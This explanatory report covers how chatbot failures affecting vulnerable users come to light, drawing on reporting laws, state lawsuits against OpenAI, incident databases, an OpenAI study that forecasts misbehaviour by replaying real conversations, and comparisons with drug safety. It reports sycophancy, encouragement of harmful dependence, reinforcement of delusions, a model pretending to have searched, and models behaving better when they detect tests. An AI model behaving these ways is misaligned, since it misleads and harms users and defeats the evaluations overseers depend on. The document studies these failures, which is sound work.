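| Law | What the company reports | When | Does harm to one user count? |
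|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Crisis referrals and suicide procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | No, only totals |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Almost never |
| AI Act (European Union) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, if the system led to it |

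The European rule comes closest to making companies report these failures instead of leaving their discovery to chance. But a company can deny that its chatbot led to a death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, and it can't report a death it never hears about. Having to report the incidents it knows about may even discourage a company from looking for more, unless the law also requires it to monitor for harm and accept reports from families.

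### State and federal investigations

Governments can also demand a company's records. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a newer inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The newer inquiry covers safety incidents in general, so vulnerable users may be only a small part of it.

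In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company and Sam Altman concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

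Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. They seek court-ordered changes to the chatbot, penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, authorities or friends.

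OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that would still be true if 1% of them spent five hours a day and the rest spent 12 minutes.

If the cases go ahead, OpenAI's internal documents and its employees' testimony could show whether anyone suppressed a warning, which families and researchers cannot find out on their own. But that may take a long time. Meta's staff objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024, and their messages became public two years later. A settlement could also end the cases before most of the documents are released.

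A settlement can still change a product. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. It agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement did not bind Meta's competitors, and Levy writes that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

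## How many failures are found before release and how many after

Nobody knows what share of chatbot failures companies find before release. Calculating it would require a list of all failures, including those a company fixed quietly, with the dates when people inside and outside the company first saw each one. Companies would also have to define a failure in the same way, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the field has no standard classification. No public dataset meets these conditions, and the dates when people inside the company first saw a failure are almost entirely missing.

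Even complete records would leave out the failures that nobody has found. The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate how many there are. Suppose a company's staff find 40 faults in a model, outside testers working separately find 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. The outsiders found 30% of the staff's faults. If they were equally likely to find any fault, they also found about 30% of all the faults, so the total is about 100. The staff would have found 40% of them, and 42 would still be undiscovered. In practice, both groups notice conspicuous faults more easily, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimated total is too low. The calculation also needs the company's list, which companies don't publish.

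### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects news stories, court filings and other public documents about harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that an event usually doesn't count as near harm if the system's own safeguard stopped it, and that a wrong answer nobody relied on is usually an "issue" rather than an incident. A fault that staff fix before launch will therefore almost never be recorded as an incident.

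Editors give each incident one date, normally that of the event, and have no field for when the developer first noticed the problem. The AI Incident Database's "reporting lag" is the time from the incident to the first published report, so it measures only how fast outsiders noticed. The database also tried to collect companies' own accounts, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents, found very few official responses.

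*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined who detected 480 incidents in the database from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings accounted for the rest.

The database probably leaves out many problems that companies detect and resolve themselves, as Mumtaz and colleagues warn, so the 5% isn't the share of all problems that companies find. If companies had caught another 4,080 problems without disclosing them, they would have found 90% of the total. The incidents also involve all kinds of AI, not just chatbots, and the researchers used a program to classify the reports without checking its results against experts' judgments.

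A larger collection has the same gap. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Companies may know about incidents they don't report, so this figure is a better measure of how open they are than of how much they detect. Only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with companies' financial filings had a date for when the harm began.

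Half of those 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed to investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before November 2024, when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But a general warning to investors doesn't show that anyone at Google had seen the fault.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, asked more directly whether any alarm had gone off. She classed 53% of 36 public failures as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The 36 failures are not a random sample, and her examples include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which has little in common with a chatbot. Even with a random sample of 36, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 69%.

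The databases have very few cases of chatbot failures with vulnerable users. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm. After removing duplicates and stories that combined several cases, the researchers were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. They treat such counts as a lower bound. By November 2025, the New York Times alone had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

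### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has come closest to directly measuring what a company can find before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 twelve messages last month. A program picks one of those messages at random and deletes everything after it, and the unreleased GPT-5.4 writes a new answer. A grading model checks that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After many thousands of replays, the share of bad answers is the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave after release. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the same grader checks its real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was.

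The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a fault that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast between about 7 and 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between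 the replay software and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

Before a launch, a company mainly wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already uses for launch decisions. That test uses hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Among faults whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

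Those percentages come from only 13 changes. The simulation was right about 12 of them and the hard prompts about 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one gave a bad reply, so the hard prompts produced no prediction. They were right in 7 of the 10 cases where they did produce one. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16. The simulation is probably the better guide, but by a smaller margin than the percentages suggest.

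For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, though it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. The assumption did well because many rates hardly changed between the two models, but it can never predict that a rate will get worse. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

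OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, which is only partly true of the final ones. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. They disclose all of this in the paper. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

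### Whether new kinds of misbehaviour appeared

The grader can count only faults that OpenAI has already defined. To find others, an automated audit searches the replayed conversations for misbehaviour outside the 20 categories. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's real use above a rate of about 1 in 35,000 replies, and the audit found none.

That threshold follows from the size of the sample. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 70,000 would occur ten times on average, but by chance it would often occur fewer than ten times. At 1 in 35,000, the average is 20, and fewer than ten would be very unlikely.

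There is little evidence that the audit would notice a new behaviour. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release, but that was the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the four models, and it was fairly common. They searched only for new "misaligned" behaviour, such as deceiving the user. A new way of encouraging a lonely person to stay online might not have counted as misaligned.

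Replaying real conversations makes it hard for models to tell they are being tested. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled almost all of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to distort the results of a replay.

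### The forecasts for vulnerable users

Three of the 20 categories cover the failures that matter most for vulnerable users. None of these three is among the 13 changes behind the 92% figure, but the paper gives their rates for GPT-5.4, shown in the table as bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
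| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three categories, the forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. The most serious error was on dependence, where the forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's rate, but replies in that category became two and a half times as common in real use. If the Thinking model wrote a hypothetical 100 million replies a day, OpenAI would have expected about 10,600 of them to fall in that category and got 32,100.

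Chance could explain the forecast error for delusions. If the researchers replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast of 3.1 is based on only about six bad replies. Chance is a poor explanation for the error on dependence, where the forecast would be based on about 21 bad replies and the real rate would have produced about 64. However, the new model may not account for all of the increase. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, perhaps because users or OpenAI's standing instructions had changed.

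The simulation did no better than the hard prompts on self-harm in the earlier models. Both correctly predicted the direction of change for two of three releases. For GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast 1.3 unsafe replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 5.0.

### What a single replayed reply leaves out

A likely weakness is that the new model writes only one reply. The chatbot's earlier messages all come from the old model, and the chat logs of delusional users suggest that a chatbot's own earlier messages have the most lasting influence on what it writes next. If the old model avoided encouraging a lonely user's attachment, the new one continues from those messages, and its own tendency to encourage attachment would build up only over many replies. The opposite error is also possible, since a safe new model may look worse when it continues from a dangerous one's messages.

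The researchers tried simulating several replies in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully. That counts against this explanation, although averaging over 20 categories could hide an improvement limited to dependence. The grader also labels only the final reply. In the invented case of Marta, who kept seeing the number 47, every reply was acceptable on its own, so the simulation would probably have passed them all.

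The sample also includes only ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Excluding attachments may remove people who send a chatbot photographs of their injuries. The study left out ChatGPT's faster everyday models, the successors to GPT-4o.

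OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. All three categories in the table are more common than that, so this limit does not prevent OpenAI from tracking them. It matters for a more specific failure, such as telling a delusional person to stop taking medication. If that happened in 1 in 200,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no case. At that rate, a chatbot that wrote a billion messages a day would do it 5,000 times a day.

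To find rare failures, the researchers suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the extra ones afterwards. If 0.01% of messages have signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a classifier could pick out about 1,000 from 10 million. OpenAI would then need to replay only those to see how the new model treats these users. This method would still miss people whose messages the classifier did not recognise.

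The method would probably have caught the flattery in HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, if anyone had told the grader to look for it. HH flattered people in single replies to ordinary questions, and replays contain many of those. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories. A grader looking for reinforced delusions might have found some in GG, the version OpenAI went back to, since the replayed conversations can be long. OpenAI would have needed a limit to judge whether the rate was unacceptable, because comparing GG only with the version before it might have shown little change.

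Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

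For vulnerable users, WildChat is probably a worse substitute than those averages suggest. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages. People who volunteer to publish their chats may also avoid telling the chatbot that they want to die.

### How long the known cases took

The table shows the earliest documented dates for six failures. The last column gives the time between the first sign inside the company and the company's public acknowledgement of the failure.

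| Failure | Release | First inside signal | First outside report | Acknowledgement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in HH | 24 April 2025 | Before release | Within days of release | 27 April 2025 | Over 3 days |
| GPT-4o and delusions | May 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months |
| ChatGPT's safeguards in the Raine case | May 2024 | December 2024 (alleged) | August 2025 | August 2025 | 8 months, if the flags existed then |
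| Romantic chatbots at Meta | Unclear | January 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 19 months |
| GPT-5 and delusions | August 2025 | By October 2025 | By November 2025 | October 2025 | Under 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 and dependence | March 2026 | By 21 April 2026 | None known | June 2026 | About 2 months |

Some of these entries were judgment calls. The March 2025 emails count as both an outside report and an inside signal because enthralled ChatGPT users sent them to Sam Altman. In the Raine case, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations but denies causing the death. The Meta staff who objected in early 2024 were discussing plans for romantic characters, while the 2025 report concerned rules for talking to children.

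None of these cases is a clear example of the public knowing about a problem before anyone at the company had a sign of it. Most of the documented delay came between that sign and the company's admission. But the table can't show how often companies have a sign before the public knows. People learn about these internal signs mainly from leaks, lawsuits and the companies themselves, so a case with a known sign is more likely to be included. Seven weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents weren't arriving, and no earlier internal sign was known.

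The sample is also biased because it omits faults that a company fixed before launch and never mentioned, and faults that nobody has found. Recent failures seem to come out faster than they really do, because the slow ones aren't public yet. If a failure began in August 2026 and took as long to emerge as Meta's did, the public would learn of it in March 2028. An average of these six lags would therefore be a poor guide to failures in general.

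### What the record of new medicines adds

Medicine has a complete list of approved products that researchers can follow for years, which chatbot research lacks. A study in the medical journal JAMA traced all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. During a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had a safety event after approval (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 FDA safety announcements.

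Half of the medicines that had a safety event went more than 4.2 years before the first one, according to Medical Xpress (2017). The figures vary with the type of medicine and the definition of an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020, and it also counts ordinary new warnings. By that measure, 69.2% of the drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years.

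Drug trials miss harms for some of the same reasons that chatbot tests do. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials used to approve a drug have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect doesn't appear in 1,000 patients, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 330. A six-month trial may also miss a harm that takes a year to develop, just as a short chatbot test can miss a delusional spiral.

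The 32% is a share of medicines and doesn't measure what share of side effects the trials caught. Suppose trials find nine side effects of every drug, and a third of the drugs later turn out to have one more. The trials would have found 96% of the known side effects. The 222 medicines also exclude every drug that a company abandoned because a trial showed it was dangerous. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbot companies miss a third of their failures.

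The FDA also decides what counts as a safety event. It can require a new warning even if the manufacturer objects, and manufacturers must pass on reports of serious side effects. Nobody does this for chatbots, so even a complete list of chatbot releases would lack a consistent record of which ones had safety problems, and a company that published every fault would look more dangerous than one that published nothing.

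Chatbot companies have one advantage over drug makers because they usually have a record of the conversation, while a drug maker rarely learns what happens after someone swallows a pill. But they have less time to find failures, since a chatbot may change every few weeks and a medicine's chemistry stays the same for decades. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which lasted unusually long, from ChatGPT 21 months after its release. That is less than half the typical time to a first safety event among medicines that had one.
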